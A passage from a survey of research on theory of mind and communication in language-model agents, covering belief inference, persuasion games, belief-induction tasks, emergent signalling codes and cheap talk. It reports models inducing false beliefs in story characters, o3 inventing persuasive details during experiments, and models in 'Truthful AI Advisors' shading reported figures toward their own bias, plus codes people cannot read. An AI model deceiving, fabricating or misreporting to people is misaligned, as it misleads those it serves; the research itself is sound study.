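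In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them behind her back, and she starts arranging the bouquet. The program's first model left out her action and gave a probability of 0.50 that she thought the roses were fresh. The program then added her action and her goal, because someone who knew about the damage would be unlikely to use those roses. Across five sets of test questions, the method raised the average score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 63.4% to 80.9%. It needs many calls to the language model, which sometimes produces irrelevant explanations or gives the wrong relative probabilities for similar ones. Still, it handles a much wider range of situations than two earlier hybrids, which, according to *Who Knows What* (2026), assumed that people were looking for objects around a house.

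*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a written record instead of an explicit Bayesian calculation. Stories tend to be told from an all-knowing viewpoint and leave out who noticed what, so one language model first turns the story into a record that lists, for every step, the state of the world and what each person observed, did and thought. In Sally's story, the entry for the step where Anne moves the marble would state that Sally doesn't see the move and still thinks the marble is in the basket. The first model isn't given the question. A second model then answers it using both the story and the record.

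The gains varied a lot. On conversations that people join and leave partway through, OpenAI's o1 answered every question correctly for 41.5% of the conversations without the record and 62.3% with it. The average improvement across all models was 11.1 percentage points on these conversations but only 2.2 on questions about deeply nested beliefs, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A record written as a bulleted list worked about as well as one written in computer-readable code, so the benefit seems to come from spelling out who knows what.

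Zhou and colleagues traced about 80% of the 64 wrong answers they examined to mistakes in the record. The model that writes the best records isn't necessarily the best at answering questions. The small model o3-mini did worse than o1 on one test, but o1's score rose from 83.5% to 94.3% when it used o3-mini's records. These are all older models, and stronger ones may need less help, but there are still reasons to keep a record. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) reports that models identify a person's current belief much better than what the person believed before, and *OmniToM* (2026) argues that a correct final answer doesn't show that a model has kept track of everyone involved.

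A record of other people's minds is most useful if it helps an agent decide what to do. Zhou and colleagues had agents draft a move, predict how the other party would take it, and then revise the draft. This raised scores for reaching a social goal by up to 18%, though a few combinations of models did worse. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to infer what the other side wants, act, and anticipate the reply. The inference and anticipation steps helped only when the model was trained on them. Skill at predicting the other side's next action was associated with better deals, but skill at inferring its preferences was not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a negotiator can know what someone wants and still misjudge what they will do.

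### "I think that you think"

Unlike the people observed so far, Marek considers what others think. He stalls because of what he expects Ines to think, so a good model of Marek has to include his model of Ines.

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) define orders of nested reasoning about a partner. An order-0 agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-1 agent assumes its partner is order 0, predicts the partner's action on that basis, and picks the best response. In general, an order-k agent assumes its partner is order k − 1. Game theorists call this level-k reasoning.

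An interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, does the same with probabilities in place of a single prediction. An ordinary POMDP agent has beliefs about the state of the world. At level l of an I-POMDP, agent i has beliefs about a larger "interactive state", which Zhang and colleagues write as

(s, bⱼ at level l − 1, gⱼ)

Above the bottom level, an agent has beliefs about the state of the world s, the other agent j's belief one level down, and j's goal. At the bottom level, an agent has beliefs only about the world, which stops the regress.

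Each extra level can enormously increase the number of possible beliefs. With four states and three parcels of probability, there are 20 possible beliefs about the world. If the agent spreads three parcels over those 20 beliefs, it can hold 1,540 different beliefs about what the other believes. One level further up there are about 610 million, and this leaves out goals and the state of the world. Practical systems consider only a few candidates or stop at a low level. Mu and colleagues stop at order 2, partly because studies suggest that people rarely go beyond it.

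Extra depth can also make coordination worse, even when computing power is no object. In one of Mu and colleagues' games, two agents repeatedly choose A or B without talking. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Suppose both have just chosen A:

- An order-0 agent sees that its partner chose A, and switches to B.
- An order-1 agent expects its partner to switch, and so stays with A.
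- An order-2 agent expects its partner to stay, and so switches to B.

An order-0 agent and an order-1 agent coordinate at once. Over 15 rounds, such pairs of language-model agents scored 75, the maximum. Two order-1 agents scored 0 because each waited for the other to move. Replacing the order-1 agent in a successful pair with an order-2 agent also reduced the score to 0, because the order-2 agent switched whenever its order-0 partner did. To coordinate in this game, an agent needs to be exactly one level away from its partner.

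An agent can't know a stranger's depth of reasoning in advance, so Mu and colleagues built one that estimates it. The agent models three possible partners, of orders 0, 1 and 2, and predicts what each would do. After every round, it checks which predictions matched the real partner's move and gives those models more influence over its next move. With partners of fixed depth, it scored between 70 and 75. Two copies that always used the most accurate model so far scored 0 when paired, because both adjusted in the same way at the same time. Copies that chose a model at random, favoring the more accurate ones, scored about 68.

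The result is strongest in simple games with rational players. When Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the agents' choices more random, mismatched pairs did far better and some matched pairs did worse. Two partners who can talk also have an easier way to settle who moves first.

### Where the inference goes wrong

The formula with β treats people's mistakes as random, with worse mistakes being rarer. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses it but acknowledges that it covers only unsystematic departures from the best choice. People also make the same mistakes repeatedly because they procrastinate, follow habits or fail to think ahead. If a man keeps putting off his tax return, an observer who treats each delay as new evidence will become increasingly confident that the man doesn't want to file it.

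Even when the mistakes are random, the observer may get β wrong. If the hospital robot assumes a β twice as high as the true one, the probabilities of a left turn become 0.94 and 0.16, and after two left turns it is 97% sure that the ward is the goal, instead of 88%. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes some errors better by modeling people as planners who look only a limited way ahead, walk for a bit, and plan again. Someone who goes down a dead end may not have planned far enough ahead to see it. This model accounts for short-sightedness, but not for habit or procrastination.

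People may also choose their actions to influence what observers infer. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) reverses the method to choose a cartoon character's movements so that viewers will infer the intended goal. The aim is to make characters easy to understand, but a person can use the same reasoning to mislead observers. Suppose one pharmacy-bound visitor in five deliberately walks like someone going to the ward. Two left turns then justify only 76% confidence that a visitor is going to the ward, and if all pharmacy-bound visitors did this, the turns would provide no evidence either way. To allow for such pretence, the robot has to add a level of nesting and guess how common it is, and if the guess is too high, the robot will suspect honest visitors.

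Even without mistakes or pretence, an agent's actions sometimes fit several explanations. In the 2009 maze study by Baker and colleagues, two of the goals often lay along the same route until the dot had passed the wall, and until then participants rated them about equally likely. Beliefs add further possibilities. A student who walks straight to the Korean truck may love Korean food or think there is nothing else on campus. More computing power won't separate these explanations, because they predict the same behaviour.

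An agent that uses Bayes' rule can also miss this ambiguity, because the rule divides all the probability among the explanations the agent has listed. If the hospital has a chapel in the same direction as the ward and the robot doesn't know about it, the robot still gives the ward a probability of 88% after two left turns. If it included the chapel and treated it as equally likely at the start, it would give the ward 47%. The assistant could make the same mistake with Marek, whose replies and calendar fit a man who is afraid of criticism, but also one who is caring for a sick parent and hasn't told anyone at work.

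## Testing whether language models keep track of other minds

If an ordinary language model can tell what someone believes, it learned to do so from text, because nobody built Bayes' rule or a list of possible goals into it. Researchers have to test a model to find out whether it has this skill, and they started with tests psychologists already had.

### From Sally's marble to altered stories

In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could answer written versions of the false-belief test. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that GPT-3 passed the usual stories but failed them after changes that look trivial to a person (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, 2026). He concluded that GPT-3 had not really understood the principle behind the stories. Most models of 2023 also did worse than children aged seven to ten on some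 other tests, but GPT-4 and Google's Flan-PaLM came close to adults on questions about nested beliefs.

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarizes the common finding that models are somewhat sensitive to what a character believes, but less so than people, and that small changes to the story can eliminate this sensitivity. The paper adds that much of this evidence came from a handful of closed models, so it is a poor basis for claims about what language models in general can learn from text.

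Most of those early models answered straight away. De Haan and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini, newer models that work through a problem in writing before answering. They also ran Claude with this reasoning switched off. Ullman's stories were public and might have been in the training text, so the team wrote two new stories for each of seven kinds of alteration. In one, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude without reasoning answered that Jake believes the box contains Nike shoes, but changed its answer when the researchers asked why.

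Claude scored 100% with reasoning and 70% without it on five of the seven kinds of story. Every model failed on the other two, except that GPT-5 gave some half-right answers. In one of these stories, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it to a suitcase. The flower isn't inside anything, so Adu should see it when he or she returns. Claude wrote in its reasoning that this was "a classic false belief task" and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

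De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because these alterations are only obvious to someone who can picture the scene. They doubt that the models were just matching a familiar plot, since that wouldn't explain the models' progress on other kinds of test. But Claude's remark suggests that the familiar plot played some part here, and two stories of each kind are too few to tell the explanations apart. The team's broader conclusion, which is probably right, is that reasoning helps a model find the correct answer more reliably without giving it a new kind of social understanding.

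### What a spectator's question leaves out

A perfect score on such stories wouldn't prove that a model keeps track of beliefs. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that a reader can predict correctly where Sally will look by applying the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without considering her beliefs. The reader also only has to predict what Sally does, not interact with her.

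Moore and colleagues distinguish two kinds of theory of mind. An agent with an associative theory of mind has learned which behaviour tends to follow which cues, while an agent with a causal one treats beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour. Planning theory of mind, an idea they take from the psychologists Mark Ho, Rebecca Saxe and Fiery Cushman, means using a causal model to choose an action that will change what somebody believes or does. The assistant could predict Marek's next refusal from his last two, but to get him to the meeting, it has to work out which of his beliefs is keeping him away and what message would change it.

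Researchers can make spectator questions harder by asking models to predict how a real person will react. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) used 200 threads from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. Models from the Gemma, Qwen, DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini families read a post and two replies, then judged which reply had persuaded the poster. In a separate task, they saw one reply and predicted what the poster would believe, feel and intend after reading it.

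The strongest model was slightly better than the best human participant at picking the persuasive reply, but the best participant was better at predicting mental states. Only three people took part, and they judged just 20 pairs of replies. The persuasive replies were also 56% longer on average, so a model could have done fairly well by favouring longer replies. The result still hints that judging what persuades people and judging what they think can be separate skills.

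### A game that rewards asking first

Moore and colleagues designed a game to separate the two. A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target knows five. The target also likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things.

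The researchers designed every game so that telling the target everything would fail. In one game, the target liked safety, speed and trust, and initially preferred proposal C. If it learned that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it would switch to A, as the persuader wanted. But if it also learned that B raises both speed and trust, it would choose B.

In the first experiment, the target is a program called a rational bot. It answers questions about its knowledge and preferences but volunteers nothing. It accepts every fact the persuader states and always picks the proposal that best fits its preferences, so flattery and eloquence have no effect. The persuader can see the target's knowledge and preferences in the REVEALED condition, but has to ask about them in the HIDDEN condition.

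A persuader who stated facts at random would rarely win. Two of the nine facts do the job, two others spoil it, and five make no difference. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of success is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding both spoilers. The bracket is the chance of having picked both useful facts, given that no spoiler came up. The product peaks at 7.5% with six picks, because a persuader who keeps talking will eventually reveal a spoiler.

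Moore and colleagues tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and compared it with 124 people who had played the same game in an earlier study. The table shows the share of games each kind of persuader won, including in the two later experiments with human targets.

| Target | Persuader | HIDDEN | REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% |
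| People playing assigned roles | o3 | 51% | 66% |
| People playing assigned roles | People | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own views | o3 | 43% | 94% |
| People with their own views | People | 37% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did nearly three times as well as people when it could see what the bot knew and wanted. In HIDDEN games, where it couldn't, o3 did no better than a persuader who disclosed five facts at random, who would win about 7% of the time. In these games, o3 asked an average of 4.7 questions about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and disclosed 2.5 facts.

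In one transcript, for example, the model opened by praising proposal A for speeding up development and raising public trust. It didn't ask what the bot valued until its fourth message, and the bot turned out to dislike both of those effects. A persuader can't take back a fact it has already shared, so anyone planning ahead would ask about the bot's values first.

Moore and colleagues read the gap between the conditions as a sign that o3 relies on association while people can use a causal model. They also list other explanations. The model may be poor at planning over several steps, or at holding information in mind and keeping track of who knows what. It may be used to helpful partners and do badly with one that volunteers nothing. The bot also relied on GPT-4o to recognise facts and questions in the persuader's messages. In a sample of 74 messages, 34 disclosed something, and GPT-4o missed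 8 of those.

Misread messages can't easily explain a gap this large, since o3 won 65% of its REVEALED games against the same bot. The other explanations are harder to dismiss. In the REVEALED games, o3 often worked out which facts would change the bot's choice, which is a large part of what a causal model is for. But when it had to find out what the bot knew and wanted first, it failed to do so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that o3 didn't plan how to learn about an unknown mind, and weaker evidence that it lacked a causal model to plan with. OpenAI's earlier o1-preview had also done worse than people, so the result is less likely to be a quirk of one model.

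### Why human targets were easier

In the second experiment, people replaced the bot as the targets of persuasion. The researchers told them what to value and paid them a bonus for choosing accordingly. o3 won 51% of the HIDDEN games, up from 6% against the bot, while human persuaders won 34%. That difference between o3 and humans could be chance, but o3's lead in the REVEALED games, 66% to 35%, is less likely to be.

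The analysis covers 184 of the 413 trials, with only 35 to 62 in each cell of the table. Players left 47 trials unfinished, and the researchers excluded another 182 because the target's first choice, before any persuasion, didn't fit the values the target had been given. These targets had probably misread the task, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it means the results describe people who were paying attention. The model's lead in REVEALED games remains when the researchers include those 182 trials.

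In HIDDEN games with human targets, o3 won while asking an average of only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues worked out that the bot, given the same messages, would have accepted the persuader's proposal in just 2% of those games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person.

Judged by their assigned values, the targets chose as well as the bot would have in about four-fifths of the games and better in the rest. But when two proposals look equally good, the bot sticks with its first preference, whereas a person may go along with the persuader because they lose nothing by it. People also say what they want without being asked. Both habits made the persuader's task easier, much as people in the Stanford studies supplied the social skill that a simple computer lacked.

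The third experiment let targets act on their own opinions, which the researchers estimated from a survey. o3 won 43% of HIDDEN games and 94% of REVEALED ones, compared with 37% and 54% for human persuaders. The 94% comes from only 18 games, of which o3 won 17. The researchers had excluded the other 65 completed games in that condition because the target's first choice didn't match the survey. When those games are included, o3 still beats human persuaders, but the difference between its own HIDDEN and REVEALED results is no longer significant.

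Persuaders in this experiment could also change what the target valued. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 won by giving people a lot of information, much of it perhaps stock arguments on the topic. Their transcripts suggest that o3 also persuaded people by inventing attractive details, which doesn't require a model of anyone's mind. In a game about ocean energy, o3 told the target that one proposal's turbines were slow and shielded to protect fish, and that 2% of the revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. These details weren't in the game, which specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or leave unchanged energy production, marine health and the coastal economy.

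Human persuaders didn't plan much either when the target was a person. In the third experiment, they asked 1.3 questions per HIDDEN game, compared with 6.1 against the bot. Moore and colleagues suggest that reasoning about causes in someone else's mind takes effort, and that people save it for when nothing easier works. So success at persuasion is poor evidence of theory of mind, for people as well as machines. The large trials of AI persuasion are poor evidence of it too, since they measure how far people's beliefs move without controlling what the persuader knows about them.

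### Creating a belief without saying a word

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tests models without conversation, so they can't rely on rhetoric. Its test, NCP-ExploreToM, lets the model control events in a story like Sally's and gives it a set of beliefs to bring about in the characters. The model can send people in and out of rooms, move objects and change their settings. For example, the goal might be for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. One solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception.

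The researchers wrote 120 goals, each combining up to three beliefs, some of them second-order. They set every goal in five places, including a hospital and a wedding reception, which made 600 tasks. Six models attempted all of them. Forty people passed two practice tasks and then did 15 tasks each. They did the tasks by dragging pictures around a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly in a text-only trial.

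GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants. For each task, the team also wrote a story in which the goal had already come about, and asked the models who believed what. The table compares the two versions on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| | Brought the beliefs about | Answered every question about them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 77% |
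| People | 55% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions as a spectator, but the worst of the four stronger models at acting. GPT-5 was the weakest spectator of those four and easily the best at acting. Its answers were also a poor guide to its actions on a particular task. It failed the questions on 102 of the tasks but still brought about the beliefs in 74 of those. Slater and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with problems that require acting. A developer would have learned little from a question-and-answer test about what these models could do with other people's beliefs.

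Models and people were both worse at inducing false beliefs than true ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high for false beliefs. This is weak evidence of alignment, though Slater and colleagues call it a positive signal, because the difference probably comes from the task and not from any reluctance to deceive. To create a true belief, an agent only has to let someone see what is there, but to create a false one it has to arrange what they miss. The difference was also much smaller for GPT-5, the most capable model. The researchers say that their results don't show when a model would choose to create a false belief.

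They also found that people's success rates varied less across the five settings than GPT-5's, with a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point compared with nearly 5. They take this as a hint that models depend on the wording of a task more than people do. They may be right, since the models as a group did significantly worse in the wedding setting than in the government building. But with 120 tasks per setting, chance alone could produce a spread of up to about 4 points for GPT-5, so it isn't well established that GPT-5 itself performs unevenly.

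These results are compatible with o3's failure against the rational bot. In Slater and colleagues' world, everyone starts with known beliefs, sees everything that happens in the room and goes wherever the model sends them. That resembles the REVEALED condition, in which o3 also did well. GPT-5 showed that it could plan how to change beliefs that it could work out from the rules, but it didn't have to discover what a stranger knows or wants. GPT-5 and its successors would be worth testing on the HIDDEN games to see whether they ask first.

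### Mistaking one's own mind for someone else's

Some failures seem to come more from the model's own point of view influencing its reasoning about others than from missing information. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word without communicating. One copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and they choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's job, they should choose "stitches", which suits both. If the tailor knows the surgeon's job but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, they should choose "scalpel". If neither knows the other's job, the researchers expect both to choose "bicycle", which is unrelated to either job.

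The 14 models tested were mostly small or medium-sized. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest large model in any of these studies, made the expected choice in nearly every game of the first two kinds. When only one player knew the other's job, most of the other models made the expected choice in 20 to 30% of games. When neither player knew, even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew. The most common mistake was to pick the word for the player's own job, as if the other player would think of it too.

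Gemini 3.1 Pro's high scores should be discounted somewhat because it also wrote the word lists, so it was partly matching its own associations. No people have played the game yet, and a human tailor and surgeon might not both choose "bicycle".

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mind or Message?*, tested for this kind of projection more directly by having pairs of language-model agents bargain over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer. Each agent had a private table of points showing how much each issue mattered to it, and on one issue both agents had the same preference. Because the researchers had generated the tables, they knew each agent's preferences exactly and could compare every deal with all 3,125 possible deals.

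The agents reached agreement in 96.2% of 160 negotiations, and the transcripts read well. Yet 76.6% of the deals missed the best outcome on the issue where both sides wanted the same thing, about the same rate as deals picked at random from those both sides would accept. Human negotiators are known to make the same mistake, because they tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want.

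The researchers then had a model read each finished transcript from one side's position and say what the other side cared about most. It was right 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Next they gave the transcripts to a reader outside the negotiation with its own points table, and changed only that table. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its priorities matched those of the person it was judging, and 51.6% when they were reversed. It had the whole negotiation to go on, so it had less reason to use its own priorities as a guide to someone else's. Rewriting the other side's messages in a more or less assertive tone made a difference of only 5.3 percentage points, and describing the other side as senior or junior made no difference.

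The title comes from another result, in which an agent correctly guessed what its partner believed about it 72.5% of the time, although the partner's belief was itself correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents follow the conversation better than the mind behind it. This comparison is less reliable than the projection test because a single model answered all 2,880 questions. When it predicted the partner's belief, it was in effect predicting its own answer to another question about the same transcript.

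The paper also doesn't estimate how much a perfect reader could have recovered, which matters because half the negotiations allowed the agents to misrepresent their priorities. It doesn't name the two model families it used either, so the results can't be compared with those for o3 or GPT-5.

### What would distinguish a causal model from association

One sign of a causal model is that an agent notices what information it is missing. It should ask more questions when the other mind is hidden and stop once it knows enough to act. Against the rational bot, people asked 3.4 questions per game in the REVEALED condition and 6.1 in the HIDDEN one. o3 also asked more in the HIDDEN condition, 4.7 compared with 3.3, but it disclosed more facts when it knew less about the target, the opposite of what a causal model should lead it to do.

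A second test compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. If a story keeps its familiar wording but the character can now see the object, the answer should change. The answer should stay the same if the evidence about a person is unchanged and only the reader's own interests differ. Claude failed the first version of this test with Adu's flower, and the model in *Mind or Message?* failed the second. Such failures are more informative than a high average score, because a model can score well by using a shortcut that happens to work on most of the questions.

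A harder test would use minds that work in unfamiliar ways. Suppose the characters in Slater and colleagues' rooms forgot everything they had seen whenever a bell rang. Someone with a causal model could learn the rule and ring the bell when it was useful. An agent that had only learned what people usually do after leaving a room would have little to guide it. Such a test would also reduce the worry about training data, since few stories contain such people.

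Even good results on all of these tests wouldn't prove what goes on inside the model. Moore and colleagues accept that behaviour can't single out one mechanism, and de Haan and colleagues deliberately treat acting as if one had a skill as equivalent to having it. For most practical purposes that seems fair, provided the tests include guarded strangers and unfamiliar situations, where associative and causal knowledge should lead to different behaviour. In easy cases the behaviour may look the same. If Marek volunteers that he is dreading the meeting because his figures are late, an assistant working from association will probably reply as well as one with a causal model. If he says only that he is busy, the assistant with a causal model has a reason to ask him something before it tries to change his mind.

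## How agents communicate

To ask Marek what is wrong, the assistant needs words that mean the same to both of them. English supplies the words, but nothing about the sound of the word "meeting" connects it with meetings. In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis explained how a signal could get a meaning without anyone agreeing on it first.

### How signals acquire meaning

Lewis used a simple game. Suppose Ines is upstairs, where she can see whether the lift is working. Marek is in the lobby and has to choose between the lift and the stairs. Ines can hold up a red card or a blue one. Both get 1 point if Marek takes the lift when it works or the stairs when it doesn't, and 0 otherwise. They have never discussed what the cards mean.

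Ines has four possible rules (red for a working lift and blue for a broken one, the reverse, always red, or always blue), and Marek has four rules for responding. Of the 16 combinations, two succeed every time. Red means "take the lift" in one of them and "take the stairs" in the other. Two combinations always fail, and the other 12 succeed half the time if the lift is as likely to work as not. Lewis called the two perfect combinations signalling systems. Once Ines and Marek are using one, neither can do better by changing only their own rule, and Lewis considered this enough for the red card to have a meaning.

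The two agents can develop a shared code by trial and error. If both start at random and repeat whatever earned a point, a lucky success with the red card makes each of them slightly more likely to use it the same way next time. *The rise and evolution of a referential code* (2026) traces this idea from Lewis to neural networks. In 2017, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni used reinforcement learning to train networks on cooperative tasks in which one had to indicate an object to the other, and the networks developed their own code. Researchers call this emergent communication.

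Language models can also invent codes, if they can remember them. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two copies of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, played Lewis's game with a limited set of signals. Agents that could see only the latest rounds did best with a moderate number of possible signals, and did worse when the code became too large for them to track. Agents with a private notebook kept benefiting from extra signals.

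People often can't read such codes, because the reward depends only on whether the receiver picks the right object. Suppose two agents have to name 16 objects, one for each combination of four colours and four shapes. Each message has two positions, with four possible symbols in each, so there are 16 messages and about 21 trillion ways to match them to the objects. All of these codes work perfectly, but only 1,152 of them (about one in 18 billion) always use one position for the colour and the other for the shape. A person could work out one of those codes from a few examples.

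Training doesn't pick among these codes at random, and researchers have looked for conditions that favour the readable ones. But accuracy alone gives little reason to expect readable codes, and *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?* (2025) points out that a code with no particular grammatical structure might even be more robust. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies pairs of agents that act in separate environments and share only the signal and the reward, so each could earn the reward while taking the signal to mean something different.

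### Understanding more than the literal message

People who share a language still leave a lot unsaid. If Marek says that some of his figures are ready, Ines will conclude that some aren't, even though his sentence would also be true if all of them were ready. The Rational Speech Acts model explains this as inverse planning applied to speech, in which the listener works out which meaning would have made those words a sensible choice.

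Suppose a speaker wants to pick out one of two faces, each equally likely to be the target. The first has only glasses, and the second has glasses and a hat. The speaker can say either "glasses" or "hat".

The model starts with a literal listener, who only rules out faces that the word doesn't fit. "Glasses" fits both faces, so this listener gives each a probability of 0.5. "Hat" fits only the second face, which gets a probability of 1.

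Next comes a speaker who chooses words by how well they would work on the literal listener:

S(word | face) ∝ L₀(face | word)^α

L₀ is the literal listener's probability for the intended face. Like β for the hospital visitor, α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best option. Here α is 1, the value *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) uses in its own example. For the first face, "glasses" has weight 0.5 and "hat" has weight 0, so the speaker always says "glasses". For the second face, the weights are 0.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives "glasses" a probability of 1/3 and "hat" 2/3.

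The last step is a listener who reasons about this speaker, using Bayes' rule:

L₁(face | word) ∝ S(word | face) × P(face)

| On hearing "glasses" | Glasses only | Glasses and hat |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the speaker would say "glasses" | 1 | 0.33 |
| That chance times the prior of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Reasoning listener's probability | 0.75 | 0.25 |

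The bottom row is the row above it divided by that row's total, 0.67. The listener considers the first face more likely because a speaker who meant the second would probably have mentioned the hat.

A more careful speaker makes the inference stronger. With α at 4, the first face gets 0.94. Prior knowledge can cancel the inference. With α at 1, if the second face was three times as likely to begin with, each face gets 0.5. The other words the speaker could have used also matter. In the game in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning* (2020), one face has a moustache, one has glasses and a moustache, and one has a hat and glasses. "Glasses" favours the face with the moustache and glasses, but with α at 1 that face gets only 0.6, because "moustache" wouldn't have singled it out either.

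All of this assumes that the speaker wants to be understood, and that both people can see the hat and know the other can see it too. If the speaker hasn't noticed the hat, not mentioning it gives the listener no information.

### Building common ground and repairing it

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation all take for granted and know that they share. Ines and Marek may both know that his figures are late, but if neither knows that the other knows, Marek can't mention "the delay" and expect Ines to understand.

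Linguists use the term "grounding" for establishing common ground. In the standard theory, which *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) traces to Clark and Schaefer in 1989, a statement enters common ground only once there is enough evidence that the listener has understood and accepted it. Suppose Marek tells Ines that the figures will be ready on Friday. She can accept this by nodding or moving on to the next topic. If she isn't sure whether he means the travel figures or the whole budget, she can ask. If she starts talking about the whole budget when he meant travel, he can correct her, which is called repair.

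Pairs communicate more efficiently as they go. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes how people settle on their own names for things and then need fewer words and corrections. Explicit requests for clarification are fairly rare. Purver found them in 418 of 11,800 turns of recorded British conversation, about 3.5%, and *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 6% from other work.

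Language models do less than people to establish common ground. Shaikh and colleagues found in 2024 that models produced far fewer grounding acts, such as questions and acknowledgements, and tended to respond as if common ground already existed. The models they tested are old now, but o3's messages to its human targets in the persuasion games also contained very few questions. Part of the reason may be that people who rate single replies during post-training prefer a complete answer over a question.

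Training models to ask more clarifying questions would help, but *Is That Clear?* (2026) warns that people who answer these questions may feel better understood and so check the model's answer less carefully, even when it is wrong.

Personal assistants have a further problem with memory. Most studies of grounding give the model the whole conversation, but an assistant that works for someone over months compresses its conversations into notes and later acts on those notes. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* examines whether grounding survives this compression. For example, a note that reads "budget meeting, Thursday" doesn't record whether Ines agreed to Thursday or the assistant only suggested it.

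### When talk is worth believing

Ines also has to decide whether to believe what she has understood. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody and nobody can check it. Suppose Marek knows whether his figures are ready, and Ines has to choose between meeting now and waiting. She wants to meet now only if they are ready.

| Figures | Ines's choice | Ines gets | Marek gets if he wants what she wants | Marek gets if he always wants to wait |
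|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Meet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ready | Wait | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Not ready | Meet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not ready | Wait | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Marek wants what Ines wants, a lie would hurt him as much as her, so she can believe him. If he always wants to wait, he will say "not ready" whatever the truth is, and she learns nothing. Game theorists call such uninformative talk babbling. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* explains that nothing more informative is possible when the parties' interests are directly opposed. Babbling can also happen when their interests match, because if Ines ignores everything Marek says, he has no reason to say anything informative.

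In most real cases, the agents' interests align only partly. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes how agents communicate in such cases. Suppose Marek needs between 0 and 30 days to finish a task, with every length equally likely, and only he knows how long he needs. Ines wants to set the deadline to match that time exactly, but Marek wants 3.6 days more. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the actual deadline and the one they wanted.

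Marek can't credibly tell Ines exactly how many days he needs. If she took his figure at face value, he would add 3.6 days, and if she learned to subtract 3.6, he would add 7.2. But he can credibly send one of two rough messages, "soon" for less than 7.8 days or "later" for more. Ines then sets the deadline in the middle of that range, at 3.9 or 18.9 days. If Marek needs 5 days, he would like a deadline of 8.6, which is closer to 3.9 than to 18.9, so he has no reason to exaggerate. The border is at 7.8 because someone who needs exactly that long wants 11.4 days, halfway between the two deadlines.

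In general, let b be the sender's bias as a share of the whole range, here 0.12. Each interval is longer than the one before by 4b, and the largest possible number of intervals is the largest N for which

2bN(N − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.01 allows seven intervals and a bias of 0.12 allows two. At 0.25 or more, only one interval is possible, so if Marek wanted an extra 7.5 days, nothing he said about his progress would be informative.

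In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in Marek's position. They measured how much the messages revealed on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (everything). At a bias of 0.12, the theory allows at most 0.18, but the models averaged 0.82. The models mostly stated the true number plus their own bias. At the smallest bias, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum, although a third of the prompts had stressed accuracy and honesty.

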